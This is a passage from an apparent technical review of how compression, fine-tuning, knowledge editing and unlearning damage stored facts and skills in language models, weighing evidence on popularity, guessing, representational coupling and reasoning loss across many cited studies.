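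That could explain why a study found no advantage for popular subjects, but it doesn't explain a disadvantage. If subject popularity had no effect, the three groups should keep similar shares of their accuracy, and the tail should come out ahead in about half of the 105 cases. Answer popularity could produce the observed pattern only if the obscure subjects in PopQA had answers that were more common than those of the popular subjects. This is possible, because an obscure village can be in a well-known country. But a popular subject could just as easily have a common answer, and the capitals of 78 countries can't show how subject and answer popularity are related in PopQA.

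The argument about known facts is right about a weakness in the retention rate. A compressed model sometimes answers correctly where the intact model was wrong, and the retention rate counts these gains as retained knowledge. They inflate the rate most where the intact model was usually wrong. The intact Llama model got about 84% of tail questions and 54% of head questions wrong. If compression turned 1% of those wrong answers into right ones, it would add about 5 points to the tail's retention rate and about 1 point to the head's.

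However, Wu and colleagues also report a loss rate, which leaves gains out. They describe it as the fraction of previously correct answers that became wrong, and this fits their results. Their printed formula instead divides the lost answers by all the questions in the group. They can't have used that formula, because they report an overall loss of 35% after removing 5% of the Llama model's layers, and the intact model had answered only 26% of the questions correctly. So the loss rates already have the restriction that Wang and Bagci ask for, and their objection applies only to the retention figures.

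Popular subjects still do worse on PopQA when measured by loss rate. In the same Llama example, the model lost 19.1% of its correct answers in the tail and 38% to 40% in the middle and head. Across all models and settings, the head had the higher loss rate in 93 of 105 cases on PopQA, but in only 48 of 105 on Head-to-Tail. When gains are excluded, the Head-to-Tail results do not support the idea that popular subjects suffer more.

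### Correct answers that are guesses

Even some of the intact model's correct answers are guesses. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden only because her name sounds Swedish.

Correct guesses could make a model's knowledge of obscure facts look more robust than it is. A model that hasn't stored an obscure person's nationality may guess a common one and sometimes be right. Compression won't necessarily disrupt this tendency, since damaged models' wrong answers also tend to be common ones. Some correct answers about obscure facts would then survive compression because they never depended on a stored fact.

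A hypothetical example shows that this can reverse the comparison. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about obscure subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. The model gets 150 of the obscure questions right, 90 of them by guessing, and 500 of the popular questions right, 20 of them by guessing. Compression then removes 40% of the obscure facts the model knew and 20% of the popular ones, while all the correct guesses stay correct.

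| | Tail | Head |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct before compression | 150 | 500 |
| Correct by guessing | 90 | 20 |
| Held facts | 60 | 480 |
| Held facts lost | 24 | 96 |
| Correct after compression | 126 | 404 |
| Retention rate | 84% | 81% |
| Share of held facts lost | 40% | 20% |

Judged by retention rate, the head appears to have suffered slightly more, but the model lost the facts it knew in the tail at twice the rate it did in the head. The loss rate (16% for the tail and 19% for the head) would also be misleading, because it counts every correct answer as a known fact.

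In the Llama example, roughly half of the correct answers in the tail would have to be guesses for held facts to have suffered equally in the head and the tail, assuming that every guess survived and the head contained hardly any. That is a lot, but perhaps not impossible for obscure subjects. The middle group is harder to explain. The model answered middle questions about as poorly as tail questions, yet it lost as large a share of its correct answers in the middle group as in the head, so low accuracy alone doesn't account for the tail's advantage. For guessing to explain it, the tail would also need many more successful guesses than the middle, perhaps because it has a different mix of questions.

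Saynova and colleagues also found that guesses and rules of thumb rely more on MLPs in later layers, at the end of the prompt, than on the middle-layer MLPs that matter for exact recall. Removing middle layers might therefore destroy recalled facts and leave guesses intact. Wu and colleagues tested a method that tends to remove layers near the middle. After it removed 10% of the layers from the Llama model, retention of tail facts was 30.5 points higher than overall retention. But Qwen and Gemma showed only small shifts until more than 15% of their layers were removed, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

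### Compression tests that favour popular facts

In PopQA, facts about less popular subjects don't always survive better than facts about popular ones. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies two recent models that keep part of their knowledge in large lookup tables. The last few tokens of the text determine which rows the model reads from these tables, and a number called a gate controls how much each row contributes to its calculations. Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number and left the rest of each model unchanged.

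DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy fell by 6.24 points from 42.23% on the quarter of questions with the least popular subjects, and by 1.51 points from 71.49% on the quarter with the most popular subjects. It therefore kept 85% of its accuracy on the least popular quarter and 98% on the most popular, the reverse of the pattern that Wu and colleagues found with the same test and the same measure of popularity. Correct guesses should have helped the least popular quarter here too, but it still did worse. The other model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, lost the most on the second-least popular quarter, but it also lost the least on the most popular one.

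In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026), after the lookup tables of a Qwen model were compressed, new errors were less common on questions about more popular subjects (logistic coefficient −0.43, interval −0.71 to −0.12). The analysis included only questions that the original model had answered correctly, so the result can't come from gains on questions it had got wrong.

The design of these models helps explain the difference. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", DeepSeek's gate is about 0.04 at the word "The" and 0.20 to 0.26 at the tokens in "Pianoplayers". The table rows for rare names therefore contribute more to the answer than the rows for common words, so errors in the rare-name rows do more harm. The model named the correct author, Anthony Burgess, when its tables were intact, but named Ellen Gilchrist when they were compressed.

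This damage affects a part of the model that rare names depend on especially heavily, so the result doesn't directly contradict a study of ordinary weights. It does suggest that subject popularity can matter in some models, though it had no clear independent effect among the capitals. Neither study of lookup tables held answer popularity constant, so that could explain part of the effect.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, gave four models the same 2,000 trivia questions. They measured how widely known each fact was by counting how many of the other models could answer the question, which avoids choosing between the popularity of its subject and that of its answer. They then rounded each model's activations, the numbers passing through it, to 4 bits. This left the weights unchanged, but their conclusions held when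 they also used 4-bit weights.

Each model lost 43% to 51% of the facts that no other model knew. Of the facts that all three other models knew, the smallest model lost 19% and the rest lost 6% to 9%. The odds of losing an answer roughly halved with each additional model that knew it.

Guesses could distort this comparison too, but in the other direction, making obscure facts look more fragile than they are. If a model guesses the most common answer, other models will probably guess it as well, so the fact will count as widely known. A correct answer that no other model gives may be a fluke that any disturbance would remove. Sathyanarayanan and Xu partly address this by comparing answers that the model gave with similar confidence. The models still lost 38% to 56% of the facts that no other model knew, compared with 9% to 12% of those that all three knew.

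The evidence that compression damages popular facts more comes mainly from one test, PopQA, which can't distinguish stored facts from guesses. The pattern in PopQA is too regular to be an accident, but it may reflect which questions fall into each group more than how models store popular facts.

### Popular answers after false updates

Zhang and colleagues studied fine-tuning, where the objections to subject popularity don't apply. They built FACTPROP, a graph of about 100,000 entities and about 433,000 facts. Each entity is a point, and each fact is an arrow from its subject to its answer. The fact that Paris is the capital of France would be an arrow from France to Paris. They used a language model to propose the facts, checked them against Wikidata, and kept only questions with a single or clearly primary answer.

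In this graph, an answer is popular if many arrows point to it, and the United States has the most. Two facts are neighbours if they share an entity, and the distance between two facts is the number of hops between them.

Zhang and colleagues then taught models false facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. For each false fact, they trained on 150 differently worded questions with the false answer. They also included 400 questions about distant facts and 100 on other material to limit damage elsewhere. They used LoRA to train Qwen models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 31 billion.

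After each update, they tested up to 30 other facts at each distance from one to five hops. They included only facts the model had answered correctly before the update, and asked each question in the same words both times. Across all models, 36% of these facts flipped, from 21% in Gemma to 52% in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

In all four models, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones, whether the update had targeted a popular fact or a rare one. Similar names explained very little of the damage, as the correlation between name similarity and flipping was 0.05 across all tested pairs. Facts whose entities had nearly the same name as the target's subject flipped 64% of the time, but they made up less than 1% of those pairs.

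Neither reply to Wu and colleagues explains away this result. Zhang and colleagues sort facts by the popularity of the answer, which Wang and Bagci found to be protective, and they count only losses among facts the model had answered correctly.

Wang and Bagci measure an answer's popularity by how often it appears in text, while Zhang and colleagues count its links in their graph. Across about 36,000 entities, the number of links had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with frequency in a sample of Wikipedia articles and 0.24 with page views. The sports broadcaster ESPN, for example, has at least 15 links in the graph but appears only once in the sampled text. Facts whose answers have many links may therefore behave differently from facts whose answers appear often in text.

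Zhang and colleagues also report that updates to popular facts spread more damage than updates to rare ones. The evidence for this is weaker. The pattern was clearest in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and noisier in the others, and a later experiment on protecting facts found the opposite. Without protection, updates to ten rare targets flipped an average of 85.1% of the tested facts, compared with 80.5% for ten popular targets. With so few targets, neither difference establishes which kind of update is more harmful.

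### Protecting facts with anchors

If popular facts are both vulnerable and closely connected to others, protecting a few of them might protect much of the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method called PopAnchor. It adds a penalty during fine-tuning whenever the model's answers to a small set of chosen questions, called anchors, move away from what they were:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{x \in A} D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_{\text{clean}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,P_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid x)\right).$$

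Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the update, and $A$ is the set of anchors, which come from parts of the graph with no connection to the target's neighbourhood. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the updated model's probabilities for an anchor differ from the original model's, and $\lambda$, set to 0.1, is the weight on this term.

The table gives average flip rates, in percent, for different choices of 100 anchors. The first row uses updates from the FACTPROP graph. The other rows use batches of 100 updates from CounterFact and MQuAKE-CF, two public collections of false facts for testing knowledge edits. Similar anchors are the questions closest in meaning to the updates.

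| Updates and model | No anchors | Random | Rare | Similar | Popular |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FACTPROP, Qwen 9B | 79.8 | 74.7 | 71.6 | – | 68.0 |
| CounterFact, Qwen 9B | 89.9 | 76.4 | 86.3 | 79.6 | 72.1 |
| CounterFact, Gemma 31B | 76.5 | 68.5 | 65.9 | 77.7 | 55.7 |
| MQuAKE-CF, Qwen 9B | 89.7 | 48.3 | 69.8 | 50.7 | 41.4 |
| MQuAKE-CF, Gemma 31B | 9.3 | 35.1 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

Popular anchors gave the lowest flip rate every time, so they are a sensible choice for this kind of penalty. On the graph, however, an update destroyed about two-thirds of the tested facts even with popular anchors.

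The other columns don't show protection rising steadily with popularity. Rare anchors did better than random ones on the graph and on CounterFact with Gemma, whereas a steady rise would have put random anchors ahead. In the last row, random anchors raised the flip rate from 9.3% to 35.1%, although they were meant to keep the model's behaviour unchanged. Differences between training runs may be large enough to hide a trend.

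The flip rates are also so high that the updates may have damaged the models generally. In the graph experiment without anchors, 93.9% of facts flipped at one hop and 74.6% still flipped at five. If the damage spread mainly through connections between facts, the rate should probably have fallen further by five hops. Zhang and colleagues tested each updated model on 50 unrelated questions to rule out a general collapse, but they don't give the scores.

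### Interference and question types

Zhang and colleagues suggest that popular facts suffer because of interference. On this account, a model uses some of the same weights and internal steps to recall many facts that share an answer, so an update that changes those weights for one fact also changes them for the others. Because more facts share a popular answer, more updates can disturb it. Rare facts may instead disappear because keeping them does little to reduce the training loss.

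Fine-tuning could harm popular facts more even though common answers have been found to survive compression better. Unlike rounding or pruning, it can weaken a whole group of related facts at once, overturning even those where the model scored the correct answer far above the alternatives.

The direct evidence for interference is limited. Zhang and colleagues measured how much an update changed a model's attention to the entity named in a question, meaning how heavily the model drew on that part of the text. One hop from the updated fact, updates to popular facts caused a larger change than updates to rare facts in all three models. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average change was 0.42 for popular facts and 0.19 for rare ones. At greater distances there was no consistent difference, although facts there still flipped. The measurement also compares popular and rare facts as targets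 of updates, so it doesn't test why neighbouring facts with popular answers are more vulnerable.

Another explanation is that popular and rare answers belong to different kinds of question. A country is the answer to many questions about where cities and companies are, so it has far more links in the graph than the developer of a particular game. If an update teaches a model, in 150 different wordings, that one American city is in Canada, the model may learn to answer "Canada" for other cities too. Many facts whose answer is the United States would then flip, because they answer the same type of question as the target. Some of the original answers may also have been default guesses, which training on a new answer could easily replace.

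A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an update flips half of the known facts about countries and a fifth of those about developers, regardless of the answer's popularity. If countries account for 80% of the facts with popular answers and 20% of those with rare answers, and developers account for the rest, then 44% of the facts with popular answers will flip, compared with 26% of those with rare answers. Popularity would appear to predict the damage even though it had no effect within either type of question.

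The same problem affects the anchors. Popular anchors may work well because they include the most common types of question, and so prevent the model from giving the new answer to all of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that relation type may contribute to their results and call for comparisons that control for it. Such a comparison would have to apply the same update and then compare popular and rare answers within the same relation, such as cities in the United States and cities in the Comoros.

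## The case that damage follows the target

Changing what a model knows may do the most damage to facts that resemble the target, whether those facts are popular or rare. For example, training a model to place one American city in Canada may also lead it to place other cities there. On this view, damage fades with distance from the target because related facts share internal representations with it. This extra damage is called coupling. Most of the evidence for coupling comes from unlearning, where the forget set makes the target explicit and researchers can measure how far other material is from it.

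### Damage in near and distant domains

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten domains using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. They drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each domain, then unlearned each of the 100 sets separately in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own output with the unwanted tokens made less likely.

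They then measured how much perplexity rose on the forget set, on other passages from the same domain and on passages from the other nine domains. For Llama under gradient ascent, it rose to 5.20, 3.80 and 2.42 times its original level, respectively. For both models and all three algorithms, the average increase was largest on the forget set and smallest on the other domains, but the size of the increase varied widely. Gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set to 12.85 times its original level, while the other two algorithms raised forget-set perplexity to between 1.05 and 1.65 times its original level in both models.

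To compare runs of different strengths, Su and colleagues define a collateral damage ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})}.$$

Here $\mathrm{PPL}_f$ is the model's perplexity on the forget set and $\mathrm{PPL}_e$ is its perplexity on the text used to check for damage. A ratio of 0 means no damage on the other text, and a ratio of 1 means as much damage there as on the forget set.

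The Llama averages give a ratio of $\ln 3.80/\ln 5.20$, or about 0.81, for the same domain, and $\ln 2.42/\ln 5.20$, or about 0.54, for the other domains. (Averaging the ratios of individual runs could give slightly different values.) The damage to passages on unrelated subjects was therefore more than half as large as the damage to the passages that Su and colleagues wanted to remove. Being in the target's domain added only 0.27, so about two-thirds of the damage in that domain also occurred in the others. Gradient ascent is an extreme case, though, because it does nothing to protect other text.

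Higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean lost facts, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and tested Llama on them before and after gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 points in the same domain and 2.9 points elsewhere. The order is the same as for perplexity, but the last two differ by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. These are also net changes, so questions that Llama answered correctly only after gradient ascent may hide some of the losses.

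An important strength of the study is that each domain is the target of ten forget sets and distant from the other 90. A domain that was merely fragile would be damaged by every forget set. Su and colleagues compared the domains pair by pair for Llama under the two gentler algorithms and found consistently greater damage when the forget set and the test passages came from the same domain, which is good evidence of coupling. But some domains were also damaged more than others when the target lay elsewhere, so the target didn't fully determine the damage.

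### Predicting the damage from the texts

If closeness to the target determines the damage, we should be able to predict the damage before unlearning. Su and colleagues trained regression models to predict $\rho$ from 80 properties of the texts. Some properties described the forget set or the test set alone, such as the length of its passages or the variety of its vocabulary. Others described the pair, such as the distance between their average embeddings. The regression models took no input from the unlearned model.

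Su and colleagues tested each predictor on a domain excluded from its training data. When they left out each of nine domains in turn, the best of three regression methods explained 53% to 87% of the variation in $\rho$, depending on the model and algorithm. On a tenth domain, kept entirely separate, it explained 58% to 89%. Choosing the best method separately for each case inflates these figures somewhat.

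The strongest single predictor was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings, and the test set suffered less damage when they were farther apart. Properties of the test set alone had weaker effects. If damage depended mainly on how fragile the material was, we would expect the opposite. However, the 80 properties included no measure of how rare the facts were or how well the model had learned them, so the comparison shows that distance matters more than passage length or vocabulary, but not whether it matters more than fragility.

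It is also unclear how well distance alone predicts damage. When the predictor used only the relation between average embeddings, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage in Llama was 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for negative preference optimization and 0.60 for UNDIAL. With all 80 properties, the correlations were 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59. But Su and colleagues elsewhere report 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL in what appears to be the same test, and they don't explain the difference.

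### Damage curves over distance

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) replaced the division into near and distant domains with a continuous scale. They identified 584 topics behind the questions in WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge often used to evaluate unlearning. For each topic, they ranked the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles and had a language model write five multiple-choice questions about each article. For influenza B virus, the closest articles cover other influenza viruses, those ranked 50th to 100th include rhinovirus, and those beyond 500th include unrelated subjects such as the database software Berkeley DB.

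The loss at distance $x$ from a target $c$ is the average fall in accuracy over all concepts $c'$ at that distance:

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c':\,d(c,c')=x}\left[U(\theta,c')-U(\theta',c')\right],$$

where $U$ is accuracy, $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta'$ is the unlearned one. Plotting $R(x)$ for every distance gives a curve in place of a single score for retained knowledge.

Rinberg and colleagues plotted these curves for eight unlearning methods applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Every method did the most harm near the target, and accuracy usually recovered with distance. The recovery was smooth under ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. Accuracy dropped steeply and stayed low at every distance under GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on retained text, and under TAR, which trains a model to resist later attempts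 to restore the knowledge.

The shape of the curve seems to depend more on the method than on the model. ELM produced nearly identical curves in four model families, ranging from 7 to 34 billion parameters. RMU, which redirects the model's internal activations on unwanted text, also produced matching curves in the two families where Rinberg and colleagues tested it.

Most unlearning methods reduced performance on the original WMDP-Bio questions much more than on new questions about the closest topics, so closeness in subject doesn't fully explain the damage. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that unlearning suppresses particular wordings more than the underlying concepts.

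Rinberg and colleagues' distance scale may also make damage look less local than it is, because they count the same question at its distance from each of several target topics. The roughly 353,000 different questions appear about 2.7 million times, or almost eight times each on average. An article might rank 600th for anthrax but fifth for influenza, and the intervention targeted both. The distant end of the curve therefore includes material close to some other target. Counting each question only at its smallest distance would avoid this problem.

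### Why an update reaches other facts

The way training changes weights explains why nearby facts might suffer. Consider one weight matrix and one token. The matrix receives a vector of activations $a$, and training sends back a gradient $g$, which describes how the loss depends on the matrix's output. A step of gradient ascent on that token changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\, g a^{\top}.$$

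Suppose that another fact produces activations $a'$ and a gradient $g'$ at the same matrix. To a first approximation, the step changes that fact's loss by

$$\eta\,(a\cdot a')(g\cdot g').$$

If the two facts have completely unrelated activations or gradients, one of these products is zero and the second fact is unaffected. If both products are large and positive, making the first fact less probable also makes the second less probable.

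In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) illustrate this with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". They computed the update that would make a small Llama model unlearn it, then compared that update with those for other sentences using cosine similarity, which is 100% when two updates point in the same direction and 0% when they are unrelated. For a single token, it equals the similarity of the activations multiplied by the similarity of the gradients.

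The update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 84% similar. Updates for more distant facts, such as that diamond contains carbon, were around 8% similar. The update for the Russian version of the sentence about France was only 16% similar, far less than the one for the English sentence about Spain, even though the Russian sentence states the same fact as the target.

Facts are "near" each other here when they use the same activations and gradients, which can differ from being close in a graph of facts. The facts about Paris and Madrid share a relation but no subject or answer, so the graph used by Zhang and colleagues, which links facts only when they share an entity, would not link them directly. This may be one reason flip rates fell so little with distance in that graph.

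The same overlap appears in ROME. For an input with key $k$, an edit to the subject with key $k_*$ changes the matrix's output by

$$\Lambda\,(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k).$$

An input with nearly the same key therefore receives nearly the full change.

Sondej and Yang's percentages measure how similar the updates are, not how many answers the model lost. An update may make Madrid less probable but still leave it as the most probable answer.

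### An exact result for a simpler model

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove how damage depends on overlap in linear regression. In this setting, each example is a vector of features $x$, and the model predicts a number by multiplying those features by its weights $\theta$ and adding the results. Let $x_f$ be the example to forget and $r_f$ the model's current error on it. One step of gradient ascent on the squared error gives

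$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 2\eta\,r_f\,x_f.$$

The prediction for another example $x_q$ changes by

$$2\eta\,r_f\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle,$$

where $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$ is the overlap between the two vectors. The error on the forgotten example grows by a factor of $1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$ at each step, so the updates get larger, but they always point in the direction of $x_f$.

Dolgova and Stich compare the result with a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten example. This matters because removing data can properly change some predictions. After $T$ steps, the expected extra squared error on a retained example is

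$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\,c\,\sigma^2 + O_p(1/n).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the data, $n$ is the number of examples, and $c$ depends on the forgotten example and the training steps but not on $x_q$. The last term becomes negligible as $n$ grows, so if all vectors have length 1, an example with an overlap of 0.9 has nine times as much extra error as one with an overlap of 0.3.

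This result is exact only for a model whose features stay fixed, but training a language model usually changes its internal representations. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) proves a weaker but more general result. If a model responds smoothly to changes in its weights, an update that changes its representation of one input must also change its representations of sufficiently similar inputs. This applies to fine-tuning, editing and unlearning, but it doesn't guarantee that the representations of dissimilar inputs change less.

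Experiments outside linear regression show the same pattern. Dolgova and Stich trained an image classifier and used gradient ascent to unlearn half of its pictures of couches. Afterwards, its accuracy on all retained training pictures was 98.6%, close to the retrained model's 99.9%. But on the remaining pictures of couches, a small part of that set, it scored 66.6%, compared with 99.7% for the retrained model.

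*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports a similar relationship in language models. After unlearning, the model's outputs changed more on retained examples whose internal representations were closer to the forget set. Change was measured by the overlap between outputs before and after unlearning. The proposed remedy is to train more often on those nearby examples.

Damage may fall mostly on the knowledge closest to the target. In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026), making an image classifier forget tigers lowered its accuracy on lions by 75%. Across the 25 retained classes, damage correlated with similarity to the forgotten class at 0.76, but most of that correlation came from the nearest class. The unlearning method includes a term that steers damage towards similar classes, and without it the correlation was 0.63.

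Training on retained examples can limit this damage, but it protects related examples less well if they are not in the retained set. Dolgova and Stich studied a method that gives the forgotten examples random labels while continuing to train on all the retained ones. They prove that, in a simple classifier, this method can restore agreement with the retrained model on every retained example and still leave errors on new examples that overlap with the forget set. A developer who checks only the retained examples could miss those errors.

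### Changing how much the domains overlap

The correlation between similarity and damage could still have another cause. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested the role of shared representations more directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models that differed in how separately they represented biology, using the same data and unlearning methods for all six.

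Each model had 254 million parameters and learned from English Wikipedia. In every layer, Wybitul and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. During special training steps, biology articles could update only these reserved heads and units. The researchers switched them off for a random tenth of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without them. The six models used these steps for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training.

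More of this training separated the representations of biology further from those of other subjects, according to three measures. Most of the change occurred between the models with 40% and 60% special steps.

Wybitul and colleagues then removed biology from each model with three methods. Weighted gradient ascent concentrates on tokens that the model predicts confidently and also trains on retained text. Weight divergence regularization pushes the weights away from their original values while training on retained text. The third method was RMU. They compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, so that each had forgotten roughly the same amount.

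At that point, under weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the loss on retained text had risen about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the most separated ones. Under weight divergence regularization, it had risen about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped.

They also tested medicine, chemistry and earth science, fields close to biology that the unlearning methods never trained on. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to the most entangled model. Weight divergence regularization gave the same order, but the error ranges overlapped. RMU showed no clear order, perhaps because it caused so little damage.

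Rarity in the training data can't explain these differences, because all six models learned from the same articles. This makes the experiment the best evidence that shared representations cause collateral damage. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone. Their training also moved biology into a small set of weights, which could itself have made it easier to remove. They measured loss on whole articles in small models, so the result doesn't establish which individual facts disappear first.

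Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, provides another kind of test. Before each update, it removes the components of the activations and gradients that are most common across the training texts. If these shared components cause much of the damage, removing them should allow more unlearning for the same amount of damage.

Sondej and Yang compared unlearning with and without CIR, using the same unlearning objective and stopping when the loss on general text had risen by 0.5%. They then tried to restore the lost knowledge by training the model on related material. After this retraining, its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions was 57.2% without CIR and 43.7% with it. Removing the shared components had therefore allowed more lasting unlearning within the same limit on damage.

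*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives that when the forget and retain sets overlap enough, no small update can both forget as much as required and keep the loss on retained data within a set limit. The clearest example is when the two sets are identical. Requiring more complete forgetting also makes it harder to stay within that limit.

### Connections inside the forgotten domain

Shared representations may also influence which of the targeted facts disappear. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with questions about Harry Potter and US senators. They scored each question by the names it mentioned, giving more weight to names closely connected to the most prominent people in the subject.

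Before unlearning, the four tested models were better at answering questions about well-connected facts, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.33 after an unlearning method that trains the model to give generic answers. After gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing other outputs, it fell to between −0.14 and −0.25, meaning that the models now tended to recall well-connected facts less often than other facts.

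Shah and colleagues explain this by interference, in which gradient ascent repeatedly disturbs the weights that well-connected facts share with the rest of the forget set. Zhang and colleagues propose the same kind of interference for popular facts.

However, the study can't separate the effect of connections from that of popularity, because the score is highest for questions about prominent people and those close to them. Shah and colleagues also rewrote questions to raise or lower the score, and recall changed as they had predicted. But they did this partly by naming more people or more specific things, which may have helped the model in other ways. They also intended to remove all these facts, so losing them was not collateral damage.

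### Nearness and fragility

None of these studies makes the rarity of the damaged fact its main variable. This matters because the neighbours of a specialized target are often specialized too, and the model may have learned them weakly. They could then fail first even if they aren't coupled to the target.

Suppose an intervention flips 30% of weakly held facts and 5% of firmly held ones, regardless of their distance from the target. If 60% of nearby facts and 20% of distant facts are weakly held, the intervention will flip 20% of the nearby facts and 10% of the distant ones. Nearby facts would appear twice as vulnerable, even though distance had no effect.

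*RippleBench* partly addresses this problem. The original model was about equally accurate at every distance, and people who saw the relevant facts did not find the nearby questions harder. But a model can be equally accurate on two groups of questions and still have different answer margins on them, and the study didn't control for popularity. The target was also always biology, so the curves might look similar if biology were more fragile than other subjects.

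Su and colleagues' design addresses that last possibility because each domain serves as both near and distant material. It doesn't control for differences between facts within a domain, and the main results concern perplexity.

Coupling and fragility can also act together. If a fact's overlap with the target determines how far an update shifts the fact's margin, a fact with a large margin and high overlap can flip while one with a small margin and low overlap does not. Among facts with the same overlap, those with the smallest margins would still flip first.

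## Whether facts fail before skills

Compression can also damage skills, such as doing arithmetic, following instructions or writing in a particular language. Researchers disagree about whether these skills fail before or after factual recall. Early studies found that models lost facts before skills, while a large comparison from 2026 found that they keep most of their knowledge but get worse at reasoning. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing scores on tests that work in different ways.

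### Early evidence that facts go first

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared how well models recall facts from their weights with how well they use information in the prompt. They pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters and recorded how many weights they could delete before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

The models tolerated pruning of 30% of their weights on one closed-book trivia test and 40% on another. The limit rose to between 50% and 60% when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. It was 70% when the passage gave a made-up answer that contradicted the real one, so the models could succeed only by using the passage. On a task that required working out a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt, the limit was 60%.

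Jin and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared large models with smaller ones trained separately, so it isn't peculiar to pruning. They also cite Jaiswal and colleagues and Yin and colleagues, who were working at the same time and noticed that pruning especially harmed tasks requiring a lot of knowledge.

The trivia comparison is reasonably fair, because the models had to write their answers both with and without the passage, and a blind guess would rarely be right. It is good evidence that recalling a fact is more fragile than finding it in a passage. But finding an answer in a passage is much easier than solving a problem in several steps, so the result doesn't show that facts fail before reasoning.

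### Evidence that reasoning goes first

In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) tested seven compression methods, mainly on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The methods included pruning, quantization and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original. They averaged each compressed model's retention rates across the tests in each category.

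After pruning half of Llama's weights with Wanda, the model kept 84% of its accuracy on knowledge tests, 73% on instruction following and 40% on reasoning. A distilled version with half the layers kept 92% of the original's accuracy on knowledge and 47% on reasoning. Quantization to 4 bits did less harm. With GPTQ, Llama kept nearly all of its accuracy on knowledge and 81% on reasoning, while Qwen kept 99% on both.

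Von Rad and colleagues suggest that developers have, in effect, tuned compression methods to preserve scores on popular knowledge tests. The calibration text, usually ordinary web text, may also contribute to the loss of reasoning. When von Rad and colleagues replaced it with mathematics and science questions, Llama's accuracy after SparseGPT pruning rose from 37% to 55% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 48% to 57% on MMLU. The new text included practice questions from GSM8K itself, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Even so, the choice of text caused some of the apparent fragility of reasoning.

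Another experiment pruned only the attention weights, only the MLPs, or only one half of the layers. Each time, Llama kept at least 93% of its accuracy on knowledge but at most 21% of its accuracy on reasoning. This result is hard to interpret because removing under 10% of the weights harmed reasoning more than removing half of them did in the main experiment.

### Correcting for guesses

The knowledge tests in *UniComp* are multiple-choice, while most of the reasoning tests require a written answer, so lucky guesses make knowledge look more robust than it is. Wang and Bagci remove this advantage by measuring accuracy above chance.

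Suppose accuracy on a test with four options falls from 70% to 50%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the model has fallen from 45 points above guessing to 25, a loss of 44%. If the model has to write its own answers and guessing almost never works, the same fall is a loss of 29%. The two losses look identical unless the scores are corrected for guessing.

The table shows the percentage of some *UniComp* scores that each compressed model kept, with this correction applied. Both versions of Wanda removed half the weights, but the 2:4 version used N:M pruning.

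| Model and method | MMLU, raw | MMLU, above guessing | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, Wanda | 66 | 43 | 25 |
| Llama, Wanda 2:4 | 45 | 7 | 6 |
| Llama, SparseGPT 2:4 | 46 | 9 | 12 |
| Llama, distilled to half the layers | 99 | 99 | 39 |
| Qwen, Wanda | 93 | 90 | 87 |

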